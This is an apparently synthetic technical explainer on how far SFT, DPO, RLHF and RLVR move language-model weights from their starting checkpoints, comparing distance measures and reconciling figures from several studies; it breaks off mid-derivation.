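# How far SFT, DPO, RLHF and RLVR move a language model's weights from where training began

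## How is the distance between two checkpoints measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network repeatedly predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then do post-training, several much shorter rounds of training that turn the network into an assistant or a model that works through hard problems step by step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Many developers publish checkpoints from before and after post-training, so anyone can subtract one from the other to see how far the weights moved.

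People compare the weights of two checkpoints partly because the difference is useful in itself. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B from its post-trained version and added the difference to the newer Llama 3.1 base model. Without any further training, the resulting model reached about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. Other researchers merge several such differences, extrapolate them past their end point, or compress them so that a fine-tuned model takes little storage beyond its base. The other reason is concern about forgetting. In *TopoTuner*, Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) freeze parts of a model during fine-tuning partly to limit the drift that can make it lose abilities from pretraining.

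### The stages, and two different starting points

*OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the model card of a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows the usual order of training. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from every stage. It pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens. In a second stage, called mid-training, it used another 50 billion tokens, half from high-quality web pages and the rest from academic text, questions and answers, instructions and mathematics. These two stages produce the base model.

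Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Ai2 then ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The model generates no answers during DPO, but it does in the last stage, reinforcement learning. Each answer it samples gets a reward, and the algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers have fitted to human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem.

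The algorithm is a separate choice from the reward. PPO is the classic algorithm for RLHF and GRPO is the most common for RLVR, but Ai2 used PPO for the RLVR stage of its 7-billion and 13-billion-weight models and GRPO for its 1-billion-weight model. Some models also skip stages. Five of the checkpoints measured in *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) come from runs that started RLVR from the base model, without SFT or DPO first.

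Each stage has a starting checkpoint, the weights from which it begins. For SFT this is normally the base model. For everything after SFT it is not, and "distance from the base" and "distance from the starting checkpoint" become different quantities. *GRRR* (2026), a study of how post-training rotates and reshapes weight matrices, splits the total accordingly:

ΔW (base to RL model) = ΔW (base to SFT model) + ΔW (SFT model to RL model)

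The update, ΔW, is the weights after training minus the weights before, so its length depends on which checkpoint counts as "before". Suppose SFT moves the weights by 10% of their size, and reinforcement learning then moves them by 0.5% in an unrelated direction. Unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so by the Pythagorean theorem the final model is √(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 10.01% from the base model, though only 0.5% from the SFT model. Someone who measured both the SFT model and the RL model against the base would get 10% and 10.01%, and might conclude that reinforcement learning moves weights about as far as SFT does, when it moved them a twentieth as far. In all the training chains that *GRRR* decomposes, SFT accounts for nearly all of the total update's length.

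### Six measures on four weights

Take a model with four weights, one of them close to zero:

- before training: 0.60, −0.40, 0.20, 0.001
- after training: 0.61, −0.40, 0.19, 0.003

Two weights changed by 0.01 and one did not change. The last changed by only 0.002, but that tripled its value. Below, w is a weight before training, w′ is the same weight after training, and sums are over all the weights.

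| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the update | ‖ΔW‖ = √Σ(w′ − w)² | 0.0143 |
| Relative norm | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ | 1.9% |
| Relative gap ratio | Σ∣w′ − w∣ / (Σ∣w∣ + Σ∣w′∣) | 0.92% |
| Mean per-weight relative change | average of ∣w′ − w∣ / ∣w∣ | 51.7% |
| Cosine between the weight vectors | Σ(w × w′) / (‖W‖ × ‖W′‖) | 0.99985 |
| Share of weights changed | weights with ∣w′ − w∣ above a tolerance / all weights | 75% |

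One small training run, then, changed this model by 0.92%, 1.9% or 51.7%, and all three figures are correct.

The Frobenius norm is ordinary straight-line distance, with the matrix unrolled into one long list of numbers. It grows with the number of weights, so four identically trained copies of a model, taken together, would have twice the norm of one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a norm of 10.4 for the SFT update of a Qwen model with half a billion weights, but that number alone doesn't show whether the change was large. Dividing by the norm of the starting weights solves this problem. In the example, the update has length √0.000204 = 0.0143, the starting weights have length √0.560001 = 0.748, and the ratio is 1.9%. The near-zero weight hardly matters here, since it contributes only 0.000004 of the 0.000204 under the root.

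Relative norm is the most common of these measures and the easiest to compare between models, but its value depends on which weights are included and how they are combined. For the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, Shiromani gives a relative norm of 0.085% and Altaf gives 0.4%. Shiromani treats the whole model as one vector. Altaf includes only the attention and feed-forward matrices, which do most of the computation inside the layers, leaves out the tables that translate between tokens and vectors, and reports averages over matrices. Either difference in method can produce a gap like this. For example, if two matrices with norms of 10 and 1 each move by 0.01, their separate relative norms are 0.1% and 1%, which average to 0.55%. Pooled into one vector, the same changes give 0.14%, about a quarter as much.

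The relative gap ratio uses absolute values where the relative norm uses squares. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Sparse but Critical* to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Its denominator is the sum of the absolute weights of both models. Because the two models' totals are nearly equal, the ratio is about half the relative L1 distance, Σ∣w′ − w∣ / Σ∣w∣. In the example, the relative L1 distance is 0.022 / 1.201 = 1.83%, and the gap ratio is 0.022 / 2.404 = 0.92%. The paper's ratio of 0.00944 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT therefore means that the total absolute change was about 1.9% of the total absolute weight.

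The halving is harmless if the reader knows about it. The gap ratio also shrinks faster than the relative norm when an update changes fewer weights. If the weights follow a bell curve and all of them move by the same amount, the gap ratio is 0.63 times the relative norm. If only a tenth of them move, it is 0.20 times the relative norm. Two updates with the same relative norm can therefore have gap ratios that differ by a factor of three, and the update that changes fewer weights has the smaller one.

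The share of weights changed counts the weights that moved by more than a chosen tolerance, regardless of how far past it they moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made this measure prominent by finding that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Papers choose different tolerances. Erol and colleagues count any move above 0.000001, while *PRISM* (2026), a study of mid-training, counts a weight only if it moved by more than 1% of its own value. In the example both rules give 75%, but an absolute tolerance of 0.005 would give 50%. Most released weights are stored in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant bits, and rounding to that format can erase small changes.

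### Why one average can exceed 12%

The mean per-weight relative change is the odd figure in the table. The four weights changed by 1.7%, 0%, 5% and 200% of their starting values, which averages to 51.7%. The near-zero weight accounts for 97% of that average. If it had started at 0.0001 and moved by the same 0.002, the mean would have been 502%, while the relative norm would still have been 1.9%. The formula is undefined for a weight that starts at exactly zero.

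The mean relative change per weight is unreliable even over billions of weights, because a bell curve centred on zero has many weights near zero. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and every one of them moves by 0.0002, so that the relative norm is 1%. Each tenfold band of weight sizes near zero, such as 0.0001 to 0.00001, holds a tenth as many weights as the band above it, but their relative changes are ten times larger. Each band therefore adds about 1.8 percentage points to the mean. The mean is 4.3% if only weights larger than 0.0001 are counted, and 11.6% if the cutoff is 0.00000001. In theory it grows without limit as the cutoff approaches zero, so the result depends on how close to zero the smallest weights lie, and hence partly on the number format.

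In *TopoTuner*, Erol and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three models on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems, for six passes through the data. The mean per-weight relative change was 12.57% for Qwen3-8B-Base, 26.12% for Llama 3.1 8B and 25.57% for Mistral 7B. Only 14.63%, 27.54% and 31.46% of the weights, respectively, moved by more than 0.000001. If the remaining weights contributed nothing to the mean, those that moved changed by an average of 81% to 95% of their starting values. Very small weights can easily change by that proportion in a short fine-tune, but weights of ordinary size do not, so the means mainly reflect changes to very small weights.

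Relative norms are usually far lower for training on this scale. Altaf found values between 1% and 13% for seven released assistants measured against their base models, and those assistants had undergone much heavier post-training than a few thousand mathematics problems. Erol and colleagues also describe the changes to individual weights as small and most parameters as close to their pretrained values. Their averages are calculated correctly but can't be compared directly with relative norms, and converting between the two requires the model weights.

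### Cosine, and checking the ancestry of a model

The cosine between two weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is tied to the relative norm. If the two checkpoints have equal norms, then

relative norm = √(2 × (1 − cosine))

A cosine of 0.995 therefore corresponds to a relative norm of 10%, and one of 0.99 to 14%. Small updates all have cosines close to 1, which makes cosine a poor measure of their size. It is much better for telling whether two checkpoints are related at all. Two independent random vectors with a billion entries have a cosine of around 0.00003, and the cosine between networks trained from different random starting values stays about that small. By the same formula, their relative norm is √2, or 141%.

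Researchers also compute the cosine between two updates instead of two models, and a value near zero is not unusual in that case. Cao and colleagues found almost no alignment between the updates of two models from the Llama 3.1 8B family, one that Meta had trained to follow instructions and one that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. In Altaf's experiments, even two DPO runs with the same recipe but different random seeds and data samples had a cosine of only 0.084 between their updates. Both runs started from the same weights and stayed close to them, but moved in different directions.

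When Altaf checked the ancestry of OLMo 2 1B, he found a cosine of 0.00 between the SFT model and the "main" revision of its stated parent over all 112 attention and feed-forward matrices, so the two do not share even their random starting values. Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025), lists the parent as OLMo-2-0425-1B. The main revision is the obvious one to subtract because users get it by default and Ai2 describes it as the final checkpoint.

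The SFT model's real parent was on a side branch. Ai2 had published the checkpoints of three mid-training runs separately, and the last checkpoint of the third run has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. By the formula above, that implies a relative norm of about 10%, which agrees with the 9.8% Altaf measured directly. Anyone who used the default download would have found a distance of around 140% and, without the cosine, might have looked for the cause in the SFT recipe. Ai2 does not explain the mismatch in its model card, and Altaf has not confirmed the cause with the maintainers.

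Cosine alone can identify a model's family but not its exact parent. The other two mid-training runs, which Ai2 calls exploratory, also reach 0.991 with the SFT model, because all three grew out of the same pretraining. To pick the parent, Altaf also relied on Ai2's statement that only the third run went into the 1B model, with no merging. Using one of the other runs would have put the SFT distance at about 13% instead of 10%. A cosine can also be low when the parent is correct. Qwen's specialist models for code and mathematics, which had far more further training than an ordinary assistant, have cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their base models. Even 0.20, though, is clearly different from the 0.00 between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints. Other common summaries would not have revealed that error. Stable rank, a measure of how concentrated an update is in a few directions, was 0.077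 for the difference between the unrelated checkpoints and 0.080 for the actual SFT update.

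## How far are released models from their starting weights at each training stage?

In released models, SFT typically moves the weights by 10% to 16% of their norm, while DPO and RLVR each move them by less than half a percent. Most of the underlying figures come from Altaf, who compared thirteen pairs of public checkpoints, and Shiromani, who worked mainly on Olmo 3 7B. Ai2 published several training routes for that model: Instruct produces a general assistant, Think produces a model that reasons at length before it answers, and five RL-Zero runs skip SFT and DPO. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) adds two RLVR runs that trained Qwen3 models on mathematics.

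Each value below is a relative norm, measured from the checkpoint where the stage began.

| Stage | Model | Average over matrices, Altaf | Whole model, Shiromani and (Qwen3 only) Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | – |
| SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | – | 12% |
| SFT | Olmo 3 7B Think | – | 15.0% |
| SFT | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | – | 16.2% |
| DPO | OLMo 2 1B | 0.4% | 0.085% |
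| DPO | Olmo 3 7B Think | – | 0.038% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | – | 0.084% |
| DPO | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | – | 0.088% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | – | 0.140% |
| RLVR after DPO | OLMo 2 1B | 0.3% | 0.053% |
| RLVR after DPO | Tülu 3 8B | – | 0.071% |
| RLVR after DPO | Olmo 3 7B Think | – | 0.081% |
| RLVR after DPO | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | – | 0.108% |
| RLVR from the base model | Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, five runs | – | 0.064% to 0.151% |
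| RLVR, all weights trained | Qwen3-14B | – | 0.10% (corrected, see below) |
| RLVR with LoRA | Qwen3-32B | – | 0.015% (corrected, see below) |
| All post-training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.2% | – |
| All post-training | SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.2% | – |
| All post-training | SmolLM2-360M | 7.6% | – |
| All post-training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.8% | – |
| All post-training | SmolLM2-135M | 8.1% | – |
| All post-training | Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | – |
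| All post-training | Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | – |
| Long further training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | – |
| Long further training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | – |
| Long further training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | – |

At a relative norm of 0.1%, the typical change is a thousandth of the typical weight, so a weight of 0.02 moves by about 0.00002. At 10% it moves by 0.002. Shiromani found that Olmo 3's weights moved by about 10% over the last 30,000 steps of its main pretraining stage and by 92% over the last million. Olmo 3's SFT stages therefore moved the weights farther than the last 30,000 steps of that stage did.

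Figures from the two columns should not be compared with each other. Dividing Altaf's 9.8% for the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B by Shiromani's 0.085% for its DPO stage would make the SFT change look 115 times as large as the DPO change. Using Altaf's measurements for both stages, it is about 25 times as large.

### Why SFT makes up nearly all of the total

OLMo 2 1B is the clearest case because Altaf measured all three of its stages in the same way. If the three updates are at right angles to one another, the finished model's distance from the base is

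√(9.8² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = √96.29 ≈ 9.81%

DPO and reinforcement learning together add about a hundredth of a percentage point because the lengths of the updates are squared. The DPO update is a 25th as long as the SFT update, so its squared length is about a 600th as large.

The total doesn't depend much on the updates being at right angles. It would be 10.5% if DPO and reinforcement learning had both moved the weights in the same direction as SFT, and 9.1% if both had moved them in the opposite direction. Altaf also measured the finished model directly against the base and found that the total change was within 0.1 percentage points of the SFT update alone, which rules out both extremes.

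*GRRR* covers more models, with twelve training chains from eight model families and sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Where reinforcement learning or DPO followed SFT, the later update was 0.4% to 17% as long as the total update. Even at 17%, if the later update is at right angles to the SFT update, the SFT update is 98.5% as long as the total.

The same study compared the directions of the SFT update and the later update, using the part of each that remixes the base model's existing input and output directions. The twelve cosines were all small. Six were more negative than chance would produce, three were slightly positive, and three looked like those between random directions. A negative cosine means the later stage undid a little of what SFT had done, though far too little to show in the total distance.

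Reinforcement learning seems to move the weights little even without SFT beforehand. The five RL-Zero runs started directly from the Olmo 3 base model and moved the weights by only 0.127% for mathematics, 0.151% for code, 0.138% for instruction following, 0.064% for general tasks and 0.090% for a mixture. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think started from the same base model and moved the weights 15.0%, about 100 to 235 times as far. Ai2 did not match the data, learning rates or numbers of steps between these runs, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone.

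### DPO and RLVR cover similar distances

On Shiromani's whole-model measure, the DPO stages range from 0.038% to 0.140% and the RLVR stages from 0.053% to 0.151%. RLVR moved the weights further than DPO in both Olmo 3 pipelines (1.2 times as far for Instruct and 2.1 times for Think), but DPO moved them further in OLMo 2 1B and in Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B. The largest DPO figure is for Zephyr 7B, which Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B and which had no RLVR stage after DPO.

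These distances are tiny but reproducible. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from the released SFT checkpoint, using Ai2's published recipe, with the 378,301 preference pairs in a different order each time. The repeats ended 0.0859% and 0.0855% from the starting weights, against 0.0852% for Ai2's own checkpoint. The order of the data evidently made almost no difference to the distance.

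The comparison also shows that rounding in storage hardly affected the length of this update. Shiromani measured the repeats in 32-bit precision and Ai2 released its checkpoint in bf16, but the relative norms agree to within 1%. Rounding has a large effect on how many weights appear to have changed.

### A stray percent sign in Verma's figures

Verma trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B for 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. For Qwen3-32B, Verma used 100 steps and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. The relative norms printed in the book are 0.001010% for the 14B model and 0.000145% for the 32B model. Taken literally, the 14B figure would be about 50 times smaller than the smallest RLVR figure from Shiromani.

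The same table in the book breaks the change down by type of weight, without percent signs. For the 14B model it lists 0.001063 for the feed-forward matrices, 0.001140 for attention, 0.000456 for the output layer, 0.000263 for the input embeddings and 0.000005 for the normalisation weights. These group values have to be consistent with the whole-model value, because

(relative norm of the whole model)² = Σ s × r²

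where r is the relative norm of one group of weights and s is that group's share of the model's squared norm. If the whole-model figure is the plain fraction 0.001010, the equation balances when the attention and feed-forward matrices hold about 85% of the squared norm. That is reasonable, since they contain the great majority of the weights. If the figure really were 0.001010%, or 0.0000101 as a fraction, those matrices could hold no more than about 0.01% of the squared norm, which is impossible in practice.

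So the percent signs are a mistake, and the correct figures are about 0.10% for the 14B run and 0.015% for the 32B run. The 14B figure is well within the range of the other RLVR results.

The mistake doesn't change the ratio between the two runs, and the 14B model still moved seven times as far. Verma attributes the difference to LoRA, but the LoRA model was also more than twice as large and trained for half as many steps. Both runs used reinforcement learning, although one figure caption in the book presents the gap as a contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning.

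*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a paper on detecting changes to models behind commercial APIs, gives a cleaner comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. It applies both methods to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for equal numbers of steps. Full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA after one step, 1,400 times after 16 steps and 250 times after 256 steps. The gap shrinks partly because LoRA's change to the weights is the product of two small matrices, one of which usually starts at zero, so the product grows slowly at first. LoRA moves the weights less, but how much less depends on when the distance is measured, so the factor of seven does not hold in general.

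### Finished assistants and specialist models

For many models, developers publish only the base and the finished assistant. In five of Altaf's seven such pairs, the weights moved between 6% and 9% from the base. Qwen2.5-1.5B moved only 1.2%, and Qwen3-0.6B moved 12.7%. In models with separate checkpoints for each stage, SFT accounts for almost all of the movement. It probably does here too, though two checkpoints alone can't confirm it.

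The updates of Qwen's specialist models are about as large as the starting weights. The mathematics model, at 156%, is even beyond the 141% that separates two unrelated networks of equal norm. A related model can exceed that limit only if its weights have grown. With g for the new norm divided by the old one, and c for the cosine between the two checkpoints,

(relative norm)² = 1 + g² − 2gc

The lowest cosine among the specialists is 0.20. At that cosine, a relative norm of 156% requires g to be 1.41, and higher cosines require a larger g. The norm of the weights must therefore have grown by roughly 40% or more during the extra training. This estimate is rough because Altaf's figures are averages over matrices. The relative norm here reflects both a change of direction and a large change of scale. Ordinary assistants, whose cosines to their base models are 0.99 or more, changed comparatively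 little in either respect.

### Update norms and directions in Llama and Qwen

Cao and colleagues measured the updates of another group of models, including Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 assistants, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama, a medical Llama model and several Qwen models. They plotted the norm of each update without dividing it by the norm of the starting weights, so their results aren't in the table. They found that the update is consistently larger in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. They take this as a sign that much of what a model learns in post-training ends up in the feed-forward layers.

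Feed-forward updates have larger norms at least partly because feed-forward blocks have more weights. In Llama 3 8B, each feed-forward block has about 4.2 times as many weights as the attention block in the same layer. If post-training changed every weight in both blocks by the same amount, the feed-forward update would still have √4.2 ≈ 2 times the norm.

The cosine similarities between the updates are more informative. The updates that turned Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 into assistants are noticeably similar, which Cao and colleagues attribute to shared training data. Updates from data with little overlap are nearly orthogonal, such as the medical model's update and those of the DeepSeek-distilled models.

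Altaf's own training runs, which kept the model and optimiser settings fixed, also support the link between the training data and the direction of the update. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, two SFT runs with different seeds and different random samples of the same instruction data produced updates with a cosine similarity of 0.189. The similarity between an SFT update and one from training on a different source was much lower, at 0.006 for Wikipedia and 0.003 for code. The two SFT runs shared 19% of their examples, which may account for some of their similarity.

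Two models can be equally far from their common base and still be far from each other. If each has moved by 10%, at right angles to the other, they are √2 × 10% ≈ 14% apart. A table of distances from the base doesn't show how far apart the models are.

### Thin evidence for classic RLHF

There is much less evidence on PPO-based RLHF than on DPO or RLVR. One of the twelve chains in *GRRR* uses PPO, going from Llama 3 8B to an SFT model and then to Llama-3-8b-rlhf-100k. SFT accounted for most of the total weight change in this chain, as in the others, and the PPO update falls within the study's general range of 0.4% to 17% of the total.

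That range is too wide to give a typical distance. If SFT moved this model by 10%, PPO moved it by between 0.04% and 1.7%. The lower end would match the DPO and RLVR stages in the table, and the upper end would be more than ten times any of Shiromani's figures for those stages. The chain supports the claim that classic RLHF moves weights much less than the SFT before it, but it doesn't establish whether RLHF moves them more or less than RLVR.

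Other chains in *GRRR*, such as OLMo 2 7B, also used PPO, but for RLVR. These runs are evidence about how PPO changes the weights, though training with a learned reward model could change them differently.

The stages are hard to measure separately partly because some developers don't release the checkpoints between them. Meta published Llama 2 as base models and finished chat models, without the SFT checkpoints, so people outside Meta can measure the total distance but not how much of it came from PPO. SFT usually accounts for nearly all of the total, which makes the total almost useless for estimating how much came from reinforcement learning.

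### What released pairs cannot show

Each released checkpoint comes from one complete training recipe, so any two rows of the table may differ in the data, the amount of data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size. For most of the models Altaf measured, the developers have not published enough detail to say which of these differences mattered. OLMo 2 is the exception, but Ai2 chose different settings for each of its stages, and the learning rate and number of steps strongly affect how far the weights move.

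Models from the same developer and generation can differ widely in how far they are from their bases. The Qwen2.5 assistant with 0.5 billion weights is 7.8% from its base, while the one with 1.5 billion is 1.2% from its base. Model size alone is a poor explanation for this sixfold drop, because the distance for the three SmolLM2 assistants falls only from 8.1% to 6.2% as the models grow more than twelvefold.

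The cause is similarly hard to isolate for the specialists. Their 89% to 156% is probably due mostly to the amount of training, but they also trained on different material from the assistants, and the released checkpoints provide no way to separate the two effects.

Models in the same family can also start from different stages of training. DeepSeek built its distilled 8B Llama model from a base model, but Cao and colleagues note that it built the 70B version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The two models therefore differ in prior post-training even when each is measured from its actual starting checkpoint.

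The ratio between two stages' updates also varies between training runs, even when the methods are the same. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT update is about 25 times the size of the DPO update. In Altaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a much smaller SFT stage, it was 7.6 times as large. Altaf calculated both ratios using one set of matrices, so the choice of measure can't explain a difference this large. Isolating the effect of the method requires training the same starting model with each method, as *Sparse but Critical* does.

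## Does reinforcement learning move weights less than supervised fine-tuning on matched training?

In nearly every experiment that trained the same model with both methods, reinforcement learning left the weights closer to where they started than SFT did. But most of these experiments also used a far lower learning rate for reinforcement learning, often a fiftieth of the SFT rate. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the learning rate largely determines the length of each step. When the rates differ this much, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning moved the weights less because of its objective or because it took shorter steps.

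There is good evidence that reinforcement learning moves weights less than SFT when each is run in the usual way. The evidence is much weaker that this would still hold if both methods took steps of equal length. The clearest comparisons at an equal learning rate are between SFT and other methods that train on the same fixed answers, not between SFT and reinforcement learning on a model's own answers.

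### Full fine-tuning on mathematics

Three studies compare the two methods with all weights trainable. *Sparse but Critical* covers two Qwen2.5 models. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, analysed several versions of Qwen3-14B. A dash means the study's training details don't list the learning rate.

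| Study | Starting checkpoint | Learning rate, RL | Learning rate, SFT | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B | – | – | gap ratio 0.00143 after RL, 0.00347 after SFT |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10⁻⁶ | – | gap ratio 0.00136 after RL, 0.00944 after SFT |
| Rajani and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | much larger updates after SFT |
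| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 98% of weights changed by either method |

*Sparse but Critical* compared SFT and reinforcement learning using the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. SFT's relative gap ratio was 2.4 times as large as reinforcement learning's on the 32B model and 6.9 times as large on the 7B model. Reinforcement learning did not move the weights less because it made fewer updates, although it isn't clear what counted as a step. In each round of the 7B reinforcement learning run, the model answered 512 problems, and its weights were then updated 16 times in succession using those answers. Reinforcement learning therefore made 16 times as many updates as SFT if a step was a full round, or the same number if a step was a single update.

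The gap ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because it gives a lower value to an update that changes fewer weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base left about 80% of the stored weights unchanged. Suppose that it also changed only a fifth of the weights here, that SFT changed all of them, and that within each run every changed weight moved by the same amount. The relative norms would then differ by

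- 2.4 × √0.2 ≈ 1.1 times for the 32B model
- 6.9 × √0.2 ≈ 3.1 times for the 7B model

These assumptions are crude, but they show that the 32B result could almost disappear under a different measure. The 7B result is more robust, but we can't attribute it to the training objective without knowing the SFT learning rate.

Rajani and colleagues matched the two runs more closely. Both used the same 91,000 or so school-level mathematics questions, excluding those with overly long worked solutions, and the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and random seed. In the GRPO run, the model wrote 28 answers to each question and learned from their rewards. In the SFT run, it learned to reproduce answers written by DeepSeek R1. The researchers saved 20 checkpoints from each run and measured how far every attention and feed-forward matrix had moved. The SFT updates were so much larger that the two sets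 of results needed different scales.

The learning rates differed by a factor of 50, which the researchers call an important confound. Two smaller differences also favoured a shorter distance for GRPO. The researchers had to cap GRPO's answers at 1,500 tokens because of memory limits, while the SFT examples could run to 4,096. OLMo 2 7B Instruct had also already gone through RLVR, so another round may have had less to change.

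They also tried to narrow the gap in learning rates by raising the GRPO rate tenfold to 10⁻⁵, which was still only a fifth of the SFT rate. The accuracy reward collapsed after around 100 steps. Tighter limits on each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model made training somewhat more stable, but the resulting model did worse on every benchmark. SFT brought less benefit at low learning rates.

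The learning rates that work well for the two methods may barely overlap, at least for this model, so a comparison at equal rates could easily be between a well-tuned run and a broken one. If so, the unmatched comparison is the right guide to how far a successful run of each kind will move the weights, though it can't isolate the cause of the difference.

### Conflicting figures for Qwen3-14B

Bai and colleagues appear to have found an exception. Their 14B checkpoints came from another group, which had trained Qwen3-14B-Base once with GRPO and twice with SFT. Both SFT runs used 47,000 mathematics problems with answers by Qwen3-32B, which had its thinking mode on for one run's answers and off for the other's. Each SFT run made one and a half passes over the data in batches of 512, or about 138 steps, close to the GRPO run's 140.

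The two SFT models and the GRPO model each differed from the base model in about 97.8% of their weights. The total size of the change was also nearly the same, at 29,462 for SFT without thinking, 29,034 for SFT with thinking and 29,134 for GRPO. Bai and colleagues concluded that the models behave differently because of their training objectives, not because one method changes the weights more.

Zhu and colleagues measured apparently the same released models and got a very different result. SFT with thinking left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3% unchanged, so GRPO changed only about 32%. Their test is equivalent to checking whether two weights are exactly equal in bf16. A looser test could only lower the share counted as changed, so the choice of tolerance can't raise 32% to 98%. A comparison at higher precision might, because it would detect changes too small for bf16.

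Precision can't explain the sizes, however. Dividing each total by the average that Bai and colleagues also report gives 443, the number of separate weight arrays in Qwen3-14B, so each total is a sum over arrays. If the terms are Frobenius norms and the change is spread evenly, a typical weight moved by roughly 0.016 for a total of about 29,000.

GRPO could not have moved the weights as far as reported. It ran for 140 steps of four updates each, or 560 updates, and Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in a single update. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight that moved in the same direction every time would end up about 0.0006 from its starting value, and the reported figure is almost 30 times as large.

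It would also be a remarkable coincidence if runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of 50 ended within 1.5% of the same distance. An error common to all three comparisons would produce this pattern. For example, the reference checkpoint might not be the models' real parent, as with the default download of OLMo 2 1B. The cause can't be determined from the published numbers. The reported count of changed weights, 1.44 billion, is also a tenth of what 98% of a 14B model should be, though this is probably an error in the exponent. These figures are poor evidence that reinforcement learning moves weights as far as SFT. Zhu and colleagues' figures are more credible, but they are counts of changed weights, not distances, and the 50-fold difference in learning rate affects them too.

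### Do the steps of reinforcement learning cancel out?

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) claim in *Not How Many, But Which* that GRPO moves weights faster than SFT. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with LoRA. As evidence, they compare how far two sets of entries in LoRA's add-on matrices moved within each run. One set was 10,000 promising entries, which they picked using the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on every weight), and the other was 10,000 random entries.

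The average squared movement of the chosen entries was 1.4 to 2.1 times that of the random ones under GRPO, and 0.24 to 0.46 times under SFT. These ratios show where the movement was concentrated, not how much there was, since a run could barely move the weights and still have a high ratio. The learning rate was also 200 times higher in the default SFT settings (2 × 10⁻⁴) than for GRPO on the Qwen models (10⁻⁶). This comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning moves weights a smaller total distance than SFT, though the claim may be true of some other quantity.

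Another measurement in the same study suggests the opposite. Sehanobish and Lovering compared the gradients from successive batches of the MATH dataset before training had changed the model. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, the SFT gradients had cosines of 0.61 to 0.85, so successive batches would push the weights in similar directions. The GRPO gradients had cosines between −0.03 and 0.04, so their directions were practically unrelated.

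How far the weights move depends heavily on whether the training steps point in the same direction. A hundred equal steps in one direction end 100 step lengths from the start, while a hundred in unrelated directions end about √100 = 10 step lengths away. When the researchers added up the gradients, 81% to 93% of the SFT signal remained, compared with 18% to 28% of the GRPO signal. With steps of equal length, SFT would therefore have moved the weights roughly three to five times as far as GRPO.

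That is some evidence that the objective itself has an effect, but the size of the effect varies widely. For the 7B model on the easier problems of GSM8K, 97% of the SFT signal and 78% of the GRPO signal survived, a ratio of only 1.2. The measurements also come from the very start of training and describe raw gradients, which Adam rescales before updating the weights.

Two studies of training on several tasks at once offer reasons why the gradients of reinforcement learning might also be smaller. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) examines the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weights. For SFT its norm is about 7.1, and for reinforcement learning it is much smaller. In GRPO, each answer has an advantage, A, which is positive if its reward is above the average of its group and negative if it is below. The advantages in a group add up to zero.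 If each answer's score is the group average s̄ plus a deviation δ, the gradient is

Σ A(s̄ + δ) = s̄ ΣA + ΣAδ = ΣAδ

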